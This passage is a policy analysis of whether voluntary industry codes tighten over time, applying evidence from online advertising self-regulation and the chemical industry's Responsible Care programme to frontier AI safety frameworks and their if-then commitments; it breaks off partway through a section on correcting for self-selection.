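# Whether voluntary industry codes tighten over time, and what the record says about frontier AI frameworks

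## What counts as a voluntary code tightening

A voluntary code is a set of practices that firms promise to follow even though no law requires them to. Firms and trade associations have written such codes for chemical plants, nuclear reactors, forestry, car emissions and online speech, often while a legislature was considering rules of its own. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published codes known as frontier AI frameworks, which set out how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks from those models, such as help with making biological weapons. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and noted that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary.

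Early codes tend to require little, and critics hold this against them. Defenders reply that a weak start is no objection, because a modest code adopted early can grow stronger as evidence, experience and public concern accumulate. This incrementalist claim is a prediction about what happens to codes after firms adopt them, and other industries have decades of experience with that.

### The incrementalist claim

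Karnofsky (2024) stated the AI version most fully in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. Nuclear regulators can estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core, which is a specific and limited hazard. AI's risks are much vaguer, there are no accident statistics, and mature risk management could take decades. Karnofsky therefore likened early commitments to a "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for a first release that is just good enough to learn from. A company tries the commitment, notices problems and revises it. The likely alternative, he argued, is to put off risk management altogether until the risks are clearer. He disclosed that his spouse is the president of Anthropic and that through her he has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

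METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) had described the expected sequence a year earlier. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and "responsible scaling policy" was its name for what most people now call a frontier AI framework. METR expected several developers to adopt reasonably strong first policies within months. Outside groups would compare and criticise these policies while the developers learned by running the tests. Regulators would then have working practices to start from and experienced people to hire. METR also expected outsiders to seek higher standards than the developers had set themselves, and it did not think voluntary commitments would be enough to contain the risk.

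Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft its policy, added a political argument in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that a first policy with "explicit holes" is still a win, and that people who win gain influence for the next round. He also argued that companies give up hypothetical future profits more readily than present ones, so strict terms for later models are easiest to obtain now. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the design of these policies, made a similar argument in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), though he said he would have significant reservations if he thought the policies made regulation harder.

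A commenter on Christiano's essay stated the claim in its most general form, that small policies that are better than nothing lead to larger ones until the result is sufficient. The same commenter described the opposing view, that political opportunities are scarce and a weak policy can use one up. Much of the disagreement is between these two views. Both are coherent, and only the history of actual codes can provide evidence for one over the other.

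To say that codes "improve" may mean that they tighten or that companies learn from experience. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended a revision that made the company's policy less binding. He wrote that he had always thought of the original as a "v1" and objected to the idea that a less binding revision is dishonourable in itself. That is a reasonable position, but companies that revise their codes in the light of experience may loosen them as well as tighten them. A loosened code is consistent with the prediction that companies learn but contradicts the prediction that codes tighten, and only the prediction of tightening answers the complaint about a weak start.

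### If-then commitments and the unwritten levels

Most of the promises in question are if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to apply a stated safeguard if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Karnofsky gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The example concerns a malicious user who has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that user a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be highly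 unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy or even store the model until it can.

Nobody can test this threshold directly, because that would mean making weapons. Developers mostly give the model easier tasks, such as answering biology questions, and treat a poor score as evidence that the model is still some way from the threshold. They can also leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the model is near the threshold.

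Until then, the commitment requires little beyond testing. People who expect dangerous models soon and people who doubt they will ever arrive can both support it, which its designers count as a strength. But because the commitment requires so little at first, a developer's willingness to sign is weak evidence that it will be willing to comply once a safeguard delays a product.

Several developers also postponed the hardest part of the drafting. Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the one below. Anthropic defined ASL-2, which covered its models at the time, and ASL-3, and committed to define ASL-4 by the time its models reached ASL-3. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, Google DeepMind's first framework listed dangerous capability levels and possible safeguards but left matching them to a later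 version. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar clause from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, under which the company will define a more advanced threshold, with stronger safeguards, once a model has reached the present one.

Anthropic had a decent reason to wait, since nobody in 2023 knew which safeguards would suit a model several generations ahead, and it thought definitions written then would almost certainly not last. But the blank clauses cover the models that could do the most harm. Even a weak code for paint factories gives some protection until a better one is written, while an unwritten safeguard gives none. The case for leaving it unwritten therefore rests entirely on what the company writes later, when strict terms will be a greater burden.

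The company that must obey the clause also writes it. When Anthropic (2026) restructured its policy, it acknowledged that it could have defined the upper levels to make compliance easy, but said that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Christiano had already raised related concerns in 2023. He valued the rule that Anthropic must publish a definition of ASL-4, with its board's approval, before scaling past ASL-3, but he also wanted more clarity about ASL-4 immediately and effective independent oversight of changes to the policy.

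### Measuring how much a code demands

A code that lasts can ratchet, stall or erode. In a ratchet, its demands rise over time and firms rarely lower them. In a stall, its demands, or compliance with them, stop rising. In erosion, firms lower the demands, make them optional or drop them. One stricter edition is not enough to establish a ratchet, because the next edition may undo it. The speed of tightening also matters. Karnofsky conceded in the Carnegie Endowment primer that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrive within a few years, if-then commitments may not have developed far enough to contain them.

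To apply any of these labels one needs a measure of stringency, meaning how much a code demands. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, found that scholars who disagreed about whether private codes were getting stricter were often measuring different things. They proposed to keep three measures apart:

- **Scope** is the range of issues that a code covers. A forestry code might deal with clearcutting and say nothing about streams.
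- **Prescriptiveness** is how specific and how mandatory the requirements are. "Take streams into account when planning" leaves nearly everything to the firm. "Leave a strip of trees along every stream" does not.
- **Performance level** is the setting in the rule, such as the width of the strip in metres.

The measures can move separately: in the two American forestry programmes that they compared on 48 issues, scope hardly changed while prescriptiveness rose.

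The strictness of an if-then commitment depends on both the safeguard and the threshold that triggers it. If the 10 percent chance in Karnofsky's example were raised to 50 percent, the safeguard would apply to fewer dangerous models, even though its wording stayed the same.

Scope, prescriptiveness and performance level are all properties of a code's text, and Judge-Lord and colleagues deliberately left auditing and enforcement aside. Judging what a code achieved also requires looking at compliance (whether firms did what they promised) and results (whether the harm declined). The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights. Results are harder to judge than compliance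 because, as Karnofsky pointed out, there are no past AI catastrophes of the kind frontier AI frameworks are meant to prevent. A year without one might mean that the safeguards worked, or that the models were not yet capable of causing one.

A hypothetical case shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose an association of paint makers with 20 factories adopts a code on solvent vapour and issues a new edition ten years later.

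| Measure | First edition | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 pages, 12 rules | 60 pages, 70 rules |
| Scope | Air emissions | Air emissions, waste water, transport, staff training |
| Prescriptiveness | Factories "should monitor" vapour | Factories must file a monthly report in a set format |
| Performance level | At most 50 grams of solvent per litre of paint | At most 50 grams of solvent per litre of paint |
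| Compliance | 16 of 20 factories meet the limit | 16 of 20 factories meet the limit |
| Results | 400 tonnes of vapour a year | 520 tonnes a year, because output grew by 30 percent |

The code has tightened a great deal if measured by the number of rules and issues it covers, but it has stalled if measured by its limit. Both readings are correct, so the association can truthfully advertise its strictest edition ever while the people who live downwind breathe more solvent than before.

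An AI framework can grow in the same way. A developer might add chapters on governance, more categories of risk and a schedule of reports without changing the protection it requires for a dangerous model. Karnofsky recommended that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks, but for this reason that measure is of limited use by itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a changelog that goes back to version 1.0 in September 2023. A long changelog is evidence that a company is working on its policy, but not of whether the policy is getting stricter or looser. Karnofsky's other measure, whether companies eventually resolve the open questions they list, is better because readers can easily see when a clause is still blank.

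### What to ask of each case

Four questions cover most of what one would want to know about a code's history:

1. Did the text tighten, and on which measure?
2. Did the members' conduct change, relative to comparable firms outside the code?
3. Did the code become law?
4. Did it lapse?

A code's text and its signatories' conduct can change independently. Firms can sign a strict code and ignore it, or improve their conduct under an unchanged code because customers or insurers are pressing them to.

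When a code did become law, it matters whether the law demanded more than the code, the same, or less. METR hoped that laws would demand more. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky said he had hoped voluntary practice would be a floor for regulation if political will was strong, and had thought it might be the best anyone could get if political will was weak. Legislators might also copy a weak code without strengthening it. The absence of a law is harder to interpret, because the code may have satisfied people who would otherwise have demanded legislation, or legislation may never have had enough votes to pass.

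A lapse is also ambiguous. Some codes end because a stricter law has replaced them, which is what incrementalists want, and others because their members stopped bothering with them.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

The question about conduct is the one that people most often answer badly. Say that the members of a safety code had 10 accidents per thousand workers when they joined and 7 a decade later. A fall of 30 percent looks like success. Now say that similar firms outside the code went from 10 to 6.5 over the same decade, because machinery got safer everywhere. The comparison that matters is the members' change minus the outsiders' change:

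(7 − 10) − (6.5 − 10) = −3 + 3.5 = +0.5

Members ended up with half an accident more than expected from the general trend. The before-and-after figure made an industry-wide improvement look like an effect of the code.

Subtracting the trend solves only part of the problem, because firms choose whether to join. A firm with a good record can join without changing much, and it would have looked better than outsiders even without the code. Other firms may join to deflect criticism of a bad record. They will look worse than outsiders at first, but may then improve faster because they have more easy repairs to make. Subtraction removes a fixed gap between the groups and any trend they share. It cannot correct for a firm that joined because it was already planning to rebuild its plants, since its accidents were going to fall anyway. Stronger evidence comes from a change that reaches members at a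 known date for reasons unrelated to their own plans, such as a new audit requirement. Even then, outsiders may copy the members, which makes the code look less effective than it was.

In AI, there is almost no comparison group of similar developers without frameworks. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky expected the most capable next-generation models to come from a small number of developers that had already shown interest in if-then commitments. A company with no framework that makes much weaker models provides little evidence of how a leading developer would have behaved without one.

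Selection also affects the record, because researchers study codes that lasted, became law or failed in public. A code that a trade association launched and then forgot leaves little to study. Suppose that ten codes are well documented and six of them, or 60 percent, tightened. If another 40 codes disappeared unnoticed and none of them tightened, the true rate is 6 in 50, or 12 percent. If 30 of those 40 tightened, it is 36 in 50, or 72 percent. Without a register of every code that firms have launched, nobody can calculate the true rate.

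Hubinger called voluntary commitments one of the most historically effective ways to shape regulation. His explanation, which is plausible, is that governments know what to do when 80 percent of an industry has committed to a standard and the rest is pressing ahead without it. He did not count how many codes had tightened, and a handful of famous cases could not have supplied that count. A single well-documented case can still refute the claim that weak codes never tighten, or the claim that they tighten automatically. It is also useful to compare the conditions under which codes tightened or eroded: who could punish a firm that broke its promise, who checked compliance, and who wrote the revisions.

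## How the threat of legislation drives and limits voluntary codes

Firms often adopt a voluntary code to reduce the demand for a stricter law that would cost them more. Economists and political scientists call this preemption. If it explains most codes, the incrementalist claim holds only conditionally, because a code should tighten while legislation looks increasingly likely and stall or lapse once legislators lose interest.

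### The preemption model

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how the threat of legislation affects industrial pollution. In the model, people who want a stricter law have to learn about the problem, organise and lobby. Firms first decide how much to cut their pollution voluntarily, and the public then decides whether a campaign is still worth the effort. If it is, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. Firms foresee this, so they choose their voluntary cuts with the public's reaction in mind.

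A simplified version with invented numbers shows where they will stop. Suppose that a law would be worth 200 to the public, and that a campaign for it would cost 60 and have a 50 percent chance of success. Without a code, the campaign's expected gain is 100, so the public campaigns. Now suppose that the firms adopt a code worth *b* to the public. People keep that benefit even if the campaign fails, so a campaign can add only the difference between the law and the code. It stops being worthwhile when

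0.5 × (200 − *b*) ≤ 60

and that is true once *b* reaches 80. The firms gain nothing by offering more. They provide 40 percent of what the law would have provided, and the campaign never starts.

If the campaign's chance of success rises to 75 percent, the code must be worth 120 to prevent it. If the chance falls to 30 percent, the expected gain from a campaign is only 60 and the firms need not offer anything. A more expensive campaign also lets the firms offer a weaker code. In each case the code is just strict enough to prevent a campaign for a law, which need not match how much restraint the problem requires.

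Companies deter commercial rivals in a similar way, for instance by building so much capacity that a newcomer would lose money. But Maxwell and colleagues point out that firms deter a political rival by making it better off, so both sides can gain. In the example, a campaign would have brought the public an expected 100 at a cost of 60, for a net gain of 40, while the code is worth 80 and costs the public nothing. The firms avoid both the law and the expense of fighting it. But if they drop the code after the campaigners have disbanded, the public has given up an expected gain of 40 for nothing.

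Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Firms cut their releases more where membership had grown, as the theory predicts. But the measure is loose, because people who join conservation groups may also boycott products or complain to the local plant manager, and firms may have been responding to that.

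### What happens when the threat changes

The same logic looks simpler from the industry's side. Suppose a law would cost an industry 100 and has a 50 percent chance of passing, so its expected cost is 50 (100 × 0.5). A code that costs 20 and cuts the chance to 10 percent lowers the total expected cost to 30 (20 for the code plus 10 for the law), so the industry should adopt it. But if an election or a shift in public mood lowers the chance to 10 percent without a code, the law's expected cost is only 10, and the code would cost twice as much as it saved even if it removed the risk completely.

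Adding a strict code that costs 45 to the industry's options shows when a code would tighten. Each total below is the cost of the code plus the remaining expected cost of the law. The effects of the two codes on the chance of a law are again invented.

| Chance of a law if there is no code | No code | Modest code | Strict code | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 50 | 20 + 10 = 30 | 45 + 0 = 45 | Modest code |
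| 90 percent | 90 | 20 + 60 = 80 | 45 + 10 = 55 | Strict code |
| 10 percent | 10 | 20 + 2 = 22 | 45 + 0 = 45 | No code |

The rows show the predicted sequence. The industry begins with a modest code, tightens it when the threat of legislation grows, and loses its reason to keep it when the threat fades. An incrementalist who saw only the first two rows would conclude that codes tighten over time and don't loosen.

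Codes sometimes survive after the threat of legislation has gone, partly because some of their costs are one-off. A factory that has already bought a filter has little reason to remove it, but a firm can save money on staff time, audits and membership fees by leaving the code. The equipment will therefore probably outlast the inspections, and the text of the code will probably outlast both, because keeping an old document on a website costs almost nothing.

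The model also treats an industry as one decision-maker, but each firm decides for itself. Divide the example among ten equal firms. Each pays 2 for the modest code and bears a tenth of the law's remaining expected cost, or 1. If one firm leaves and the chance of a law rises from 10 to 14 percent, that firm saves 2 and adds only 0.4 to its own expected cost, so it is better off leaving. But if all ten leave, the chance goes back to 50 percent and each firm faces an expected cost of 5 instead of 3. Free riding, in which a firm enjoys the protection or good name that a code provides without paying for it, can therefore end a code that the industry would be better off keeping.

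### Do modest codes reduce the demand for law?

A voluntary code can preempt legislation only if people who might have asked for a law are satisfied with less. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) reports experiments that tested this on voters, activists and government officials, the groups that would have to demand an environmental law, campaign for it or write it. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes by firms made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation.

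Perhaps unsurprisingly, voters with little time for the subject accept a partial solution. The result for activists and officials is more striking, because they have more reason to notice a weak programme. The experiment also avoids the problem of firms choosing whether to join, because the researchers controlled what participants learned. But answers in an experiment are only indirect evidence of how legislators would vote, since lobbyists, party leaders and the news also influence them.

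Malhotra and colleagues observed the strongest effects when every company in an industry joined. The preemption model may explain this. If a fifth of an industry stays outside a code, a law would still be useful because it would cover that fifth. Once everyone has joined, the only remaining arguments for a law are that the code is too weak or that firms may break it, and these are harder to explain to someone who has just heard that the whole industry is acting. Universal membership therefore spreads a safeguard to every firm but weakens the pressure to make it stricter.

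### Whether threatened firms keep their promises

A firm that signs a code to calm legislators needs only to appear to follow it. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined when promises to self-regulate change what firms do. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to plants that looked for their own violations, reported them and corrected them. Plants that accepted were in effect promising to police themselves, and Short and Toffel examined whether their compliance then improved.

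Short and Toffel found that plants were more likely to keep a promise to regulate themselves when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. A plausible explanation is that a threat brings in reluctant firms that only want to get rid of it. Plants with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

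In a companion paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found that plants that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The evidence was strong for plants with clean records, but there was none for plants with more problematic records. They also found that regulators scrutinized plants less after they made the commitment. That may be a sensible use of inspectors when a plant has a clean record. But close scrutiny was one of the conditions under which plants kept their word, so regulators who relax because a firm has promised to behave may remove a reason for it to keep the promise.

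All these plants were already bound by law and subject to inspection, and only their self-policing was voluntary. Many voluntary codes have no comparable legal backing, so the findings probably overstate how well such codes work.

### The Network Advertising Initiative

Online advertising in the United States comes close to a natural test of the theory, because the threat of legislation rose, fell and rose again within a decade. In the late 1990s, advertising networks such as DoubleClick placed adverts on many websites. They used cookies, small files stored in a visitor's browser, to follow people from site to site and build profiles of their interests. Most people did not know about it.

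In the spring of 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, invited the advertising networks to discuss self-regulation. They announced the Network Advertising Initiative at an FTC workshop that November (Dixon 2007, *The Network Advertising Initiative*). The FTC (2000) increased the pressure in May 2000 by asking Congress for a general law on online privacy, after a survey found that far too few websites met basic standards. In June it reported to Congress on profiling but held back its recommendations because, as the FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000) explained, talks with the industry were still going on. The companies were therefore negotiating their code with an agency that was about to advise Congress on whether to regulate them.

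They published the code in July 2000. Members promised not to use sensitive information about identifiable people, such as medical or financial data, to target adverts. They would ask permission before attaching a name to browsing records collected anonymously. People who objected to targeting could visit the initiative's website and get an "opt-out cookie", which signalled to members' servers not to target them. Members also agreed to let an outside organisation enforce the code or to publish independent audits.

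The FTC (2000) unanimously applauded the self-regulatory proposal but asked Congress for a law to back it up. The program's members accounted for over 90 percent of the network advertising industry by revenue and ads served. The agency argued that only a law could bind the rest, and that self-regulation could not deal with "drop-outs from the self-regulatory program."

The drop-outs soon followed. Congress did not pass the law, and the FTC changed its position under a new chairman, Timothy Muris, who took office in June 2001. That October, in what CBS News' *A New Approach To Privacy* (2001) called a reversal of Clinton-era policy, he said that the agency would rely on existing laws. He thought it too soon to conclude that anyone could draft workable legislation, according to eWeek's *FTCs Muris Says No to Privacy Legislation* (2001). Dixon, who directed an advocacy group called the World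 Privacy Forum, later used archived web pages to reconstruct the initiative's membership:

| Date | Full members | Associate members |
|---|---|---|
| November 2000 | 12 | 0 |
| November 2001 | 5 | 0 |
| November 2002 | 2 | 3 |
| November 2003 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2004 | 4 | 2 |
| November 2005 | 7 | 17 |
| November 2006 | 8 | 17 |
| August 2007 | 10 | 0 |

In 2002, the initiative created an associate category that did not require companies to follow the code. Associates outnumbered full members by about two to one in 2005 and 2006.

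Some of the early drop in membership had other causes. The dot-com crash was closing and merging internet companies at the time. Chief Marketer's *FTC Chairman Calls for Moderate Privacy Agenda* (2001) reported that Muris cited the internet's slowing growth as a reason for caution about new laws. The twelve members in 2000 included NetGravity, a division of DoubleClick. Counting companies also exaggerates the decline in coverage, because DoubleClick was one of the largest networks and never left. But bankruptcy cannot explain why L90 and 24/7 Media, both full members in November 2001, were only associates a year later. They were still in business and still wanted to be listed, but they no longer accepted the obligations.

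In his *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference* (2001), Muris still promised a strong privacy agenda, and he planned to raise the resources for consumer privacy by 50 percent. More enforcement combined with less legislation may have discouraged firms from signing codes. The FTC can act against a company that breaks a public promise, and signing a code gives the agency a promise to enforce.

Enforcement of the code also weakened. The initiative had appointed TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, to handle complaints. In March 2002 TRUSTe reported 30 complaints, all about opt-out cookies. From January 2003 it published only the number of complaints it had resolved, from 2005 it stopped reporting their subject, and from September 2006 it left the initiative out of its reports. TRUSTe was an associate member of the initiative in 2005. Dixon found no public evidence that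 TRUSTe had ever carried out the random audits that the code called for.

Compliance with the code eroded, and its text stayed as it was in July 2000 while the technology changed. By 2007 a company could track people with identifiers stored by the Flash video player or in the browser's cache, and the code covered neither. People who worried about tracking often cleared their cookies, which also deleted the opt-out cookie and made them targets again. An executive at Tacoda, a member company, described this problem at an industry conference.

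The FTC returned to the subject with a two-day workshop in November 2007. After the agency scheduled the workshop, several companies joined the initiative or announced that they would. The World Privacy Forum (2011) wrote that the initiative did nothing to keep its standards up to date until 2008, when the FTC was again paying attention.

Dixon concluded that the industry supported self-regulation, or appeared to, only when alternatives were under consideration. The membership figures mostly support this, but full membership rose from two to eight between 2003 and 2006, before the FTC's workshop. More companies were entering the business in those years, and some may have joined to reassure customers or to look established. Still, membership did not keep up with the industry's growth. An industry expert quoted by Dixon counted at least 50 companies selling behavioural targeting in mid-2007,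 about 10 of them full members. Dixon wrote the report as testimony for the workshop and wanted the FTC to act, but the member lists and TRUSTe reports it relies on were public records.

The revival lasted. The Network Advertising Initiative's *2013 NAI Compliance Report* (2013) described a nine-month review of members by its own compliance team. During the debate over "Do Not Track", a proposed browser setting that would ask companies not to follow a user, a representative told AdExchanger, in *Think Do Not Track Is Defined*, that the body had about 95 members and updated its standards constantly. The Network Advertising Initiative's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 74 members and more than 70 completed privacy reviews. These are the organisation's own accounts, and a review by its own staff is not a third-party audit. Even so, checking members every year is a clear improvement on what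 the body did in 2003. The threat of law also persisted this time, as California passed a broad privacy law in 2018 and other states followed.

The World Privacy Forum found that most of the privacy self-regulation organisations that American industry set up in the first wave, between 1997 and 2007, had disappeared. The Online Privacy Alliance, whose guidelines the advertisers' code had incorporated, reported its last activity in 2001.

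### Can a code make a later law easier to pass?

Defenders of weak codes can fairly reply that a code may reduce the immediate demand for a law and still help legislators later, as METR hoped the AI frameworks would. Some codes have become law, including European codes on car emissions and online platforms. The advertisers' code also offers some support for this reply. InternetNews' *Industry Reacts to FTC Online Profiling Report* noted that the FTC recommended legislation along the same lines as the code. The FTC planned to use the law to extend the industry's rules to companies that had not signed.

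This was very close to the situation Hubinger had in mind, in which 80 percent of an industry has committed to a standard. In 2000, 90 percent had committed to a written standard and the responsible agency had asked for a law to cover the rest, but Congress did not act. Congress might not have acted without the code either, so the episode does not prove that the code prevented a law, but it does show that a template and broad participation are not enough to produce one.

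At least one official used the code as an argument for waiting. Commissioner Swindle, who dissented from the FTC's call for legislation, pointed to new technology and to the industry initiatives he was hearing about every week. He asked why the agency should not give them a chance before resorting to "the heavy hand of government intervention" (Swindle 2000). His colleagues had read the same code and concluded that it showed what a law should contain. Both reactions were reasonable, and a company that publishes a code cannot control which one prevails.

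Whether the public gains overall depends on how much a code lowers the chance of a law and how much it improves any law that passes. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a code cuts the chance of a law from 50 to 10 percent. Leaving aside what the code achieves by itself, the improved law would have to be worth five times as much as the original to make up for the lower chance. If the code cut the chance only to 40 percent, an improvement of a quarter would be enough. Malhotra and colleagues found that modest programmes do lower the demand for strict regulation, so the loss is real, but nobody has measured the gain from better drafting as carefully.

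A code also has to be up to date to be a useful template for legislation. If Congress had acted in 2000, it could have copied a code that matched the technology of the day. By 2007, the same text would have given it rules for cookies when the industry was already moving to other methods. Once the threat of legislation faded, members no longer had a reason to update the code, which made it less useful as a basis for later law.

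## Responsible Care: a chemical industry code before and after outside audits

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, has lasted much longer than the online advertisers' code, which lost most of its members soon after Congress failed to act. The American version of Responsible Care relied on members' self-reports for about fifteen years, then made outside certification compulsory. American plants above a certain size must tell the government how much toxic material they release, whether or not their owners have joined the code. Researchers can therefore compare members with non-members before and after the change.

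### How the code began

In the early 1980s Dow Chemical's Canadian company measured public opinion at different distances from its plants, as Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop recount in *Responsible Care* (2004). People within six kilometres had views about Dow itself, but those farther away judged it by their opinion of the whole chemical industry, so running a good plant did little for the company's reputation. Public opinion of the industry was getting worse. An accident at a factory in Seveso, Italy, had contaminated the surrounding area in 1976, and a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984.

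The Canadian code began in 1979, when the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page, non-binding statement of good intentions. A dozen companies signed it in 1983. Others refused, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge would use it as the standard of proper care after an accident. In 1984, the year of the Bhopal disaster, the association made signing a condition of membership. It hoped to forestall regulation, since the government was reviewing its law on toxic substances.

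The association then expanded its page of intentions into six codes of practice with 152 elements, and gave each new member three years to carry them out. It made the reporting of emissions compulsory in 1993. In 1994 it began sending verification teams to members, each with industry experts, a representative of the programme's outside advisory panel and a resident of the local community. By 1999 members had cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 percent from the 1992 level. Moffet and colleagues warn against crediting the code with the whole cut, because new reporting laws, legal limits on some chemicals and a government programme were also pushing emissions down. Members also owned more than 90 percent of the country's chemical manufacturing capacity, which left few non-members to compare them with.

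The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted its own version of Responsible Care in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health, distribution and customers' handling of products.

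None of the codes set a level of performance. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each firm decide how much. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) notes that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress every year and submitted the results, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Its stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the code, but it had not expelled any by the time King and Lenox wrote.

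This leniency had several causes. Antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors may agree to impose on one another. The association's board consisted of executives from the firms it would have had to punish. The association also depended on those firms' dues, and as Nash explains in *Industry Codes of Practice*, a firm that resigns still enjoys many of the benefits of the association's lobbying. Canadian officials also argued that the public still sees an expelled company as part of the industry, but its former colleagues can no longer press it to improve.

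### Free riding and adverse selection

Dow's survey shows why the industry needed a joint effort and why that effort was fragile. If the public judges all chemical companies together, each can free ride on what the others spend on safety. A firm can stay outside the code, paying no dues and making no promises, or it can sign and then do little. Economists call the second case moral hazard, because the protection of membership weakens the firm's reason to be careful.

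Adverse selection concerns which companies join. A company with a bad record has more to gain from a respectable label, which may soften criticism or help it show in court that it followed normal practice. An invented example with yearly figures shows how this depends on enforcement.

| | Clean firm | Dirty firm |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the label | 3 | 10 |
| Dues | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of really following the code | 1 | 12 |
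| Gain from joining if nobody checks | 2 | 9 |
| Gain from joining if the association expels firms that do not comply | 1 | −3 |

If nobody checks, both firms can join and do nothing more, and the dirty firm gains the most. Once expulsion is a real threat, the dirty firm stays out. That protects the label, but the code no longer covers the firm whose conduct most needs to change.

Some companies will support a code even when others free ride. Dow and DuPont were so large and closely identified with chemicals that they suffered much of the damage from the industry's bad name. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, argues that these leaders kept the programme credible and that laggards used the leaders' credibility as cover. He also describes a comparison of four trade association programmes, covering more than 4,000 firms in chemicals,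 textiles and paper. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members. Four programmes are too few to prove that expulsion made the difference, but the pattern is consistent with that explanation.

There is evidence that the label benefited chemical companies. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major industry crisis, and that this spillover shrank once the industry set up its self-regulatory body. The code therefore gave firms some of the protection they wanted while nobody was checking their compliance.

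### Who joined, and how fast they improved

King and Lenox tested these ideas with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which manufacturers report their releases of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members tended to be large, so they owned about a third of the facilities.

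King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by the inverse of its "reportable quantity", the smallest spill that a company must report to the authorities. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Unweighted totals would have been misleading because the inventory includes both phosgene, a war gas, and food colouring.

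They then asked whether each facility released more than one would expect. For every narrow branch of the industry and every year, they estimated the usual relation between size and emissions:

expected emissions = *a* + *b* × size + *c* × size²

A plant's relative emissions score is its actual emissions minus the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry, put on a standard scale. A positive score means the plant is dirtier than others of its size in the same branch. A company's score is the average for its plants, weighted by their share of its production, and the company improves when its score falls from one year to the next. This method doesn't penalise a company for being big or for working in a dirty branch.

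The results on membership supported both accounts of why firms join. Larger companies, companies concentrated in chemicals and companies with well-known names were more likely to be members. (To measure how well known a company was, King and Lenox asked business students which names they recognised.) But members also worked in dirtier branches of the industry and had higher emissions than expected for their size and branch. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 looked much like the founding members, so there was no later influx of polluters.

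After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members by 0.045 points a year, a small but statistically significant gap on a scale where the standard deviation between firms was 0.8. King and Lenox then compared each firm only with itself, to remove fixed differences between companies. The estimate was still negative but no longer significant. This comparison relies on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox concluded that the evidence for harm was weak. They were more confident that the code had not made members improve faster.

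Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the period. The decline sped up after 1989, but mostly among non-members. In the firm-level estimates, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to non-members. If so, the comparison understates the code's benefit. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully in 1990, in which case they only looked dirtier at the start.

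### Correcting for the choice to join

Companies' choice to join could still have distorted these comparisons in either direction. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger) dealt with this by using instrumental variables, which affect whether a company joins but have no direct effect on pollution at the plant under study.

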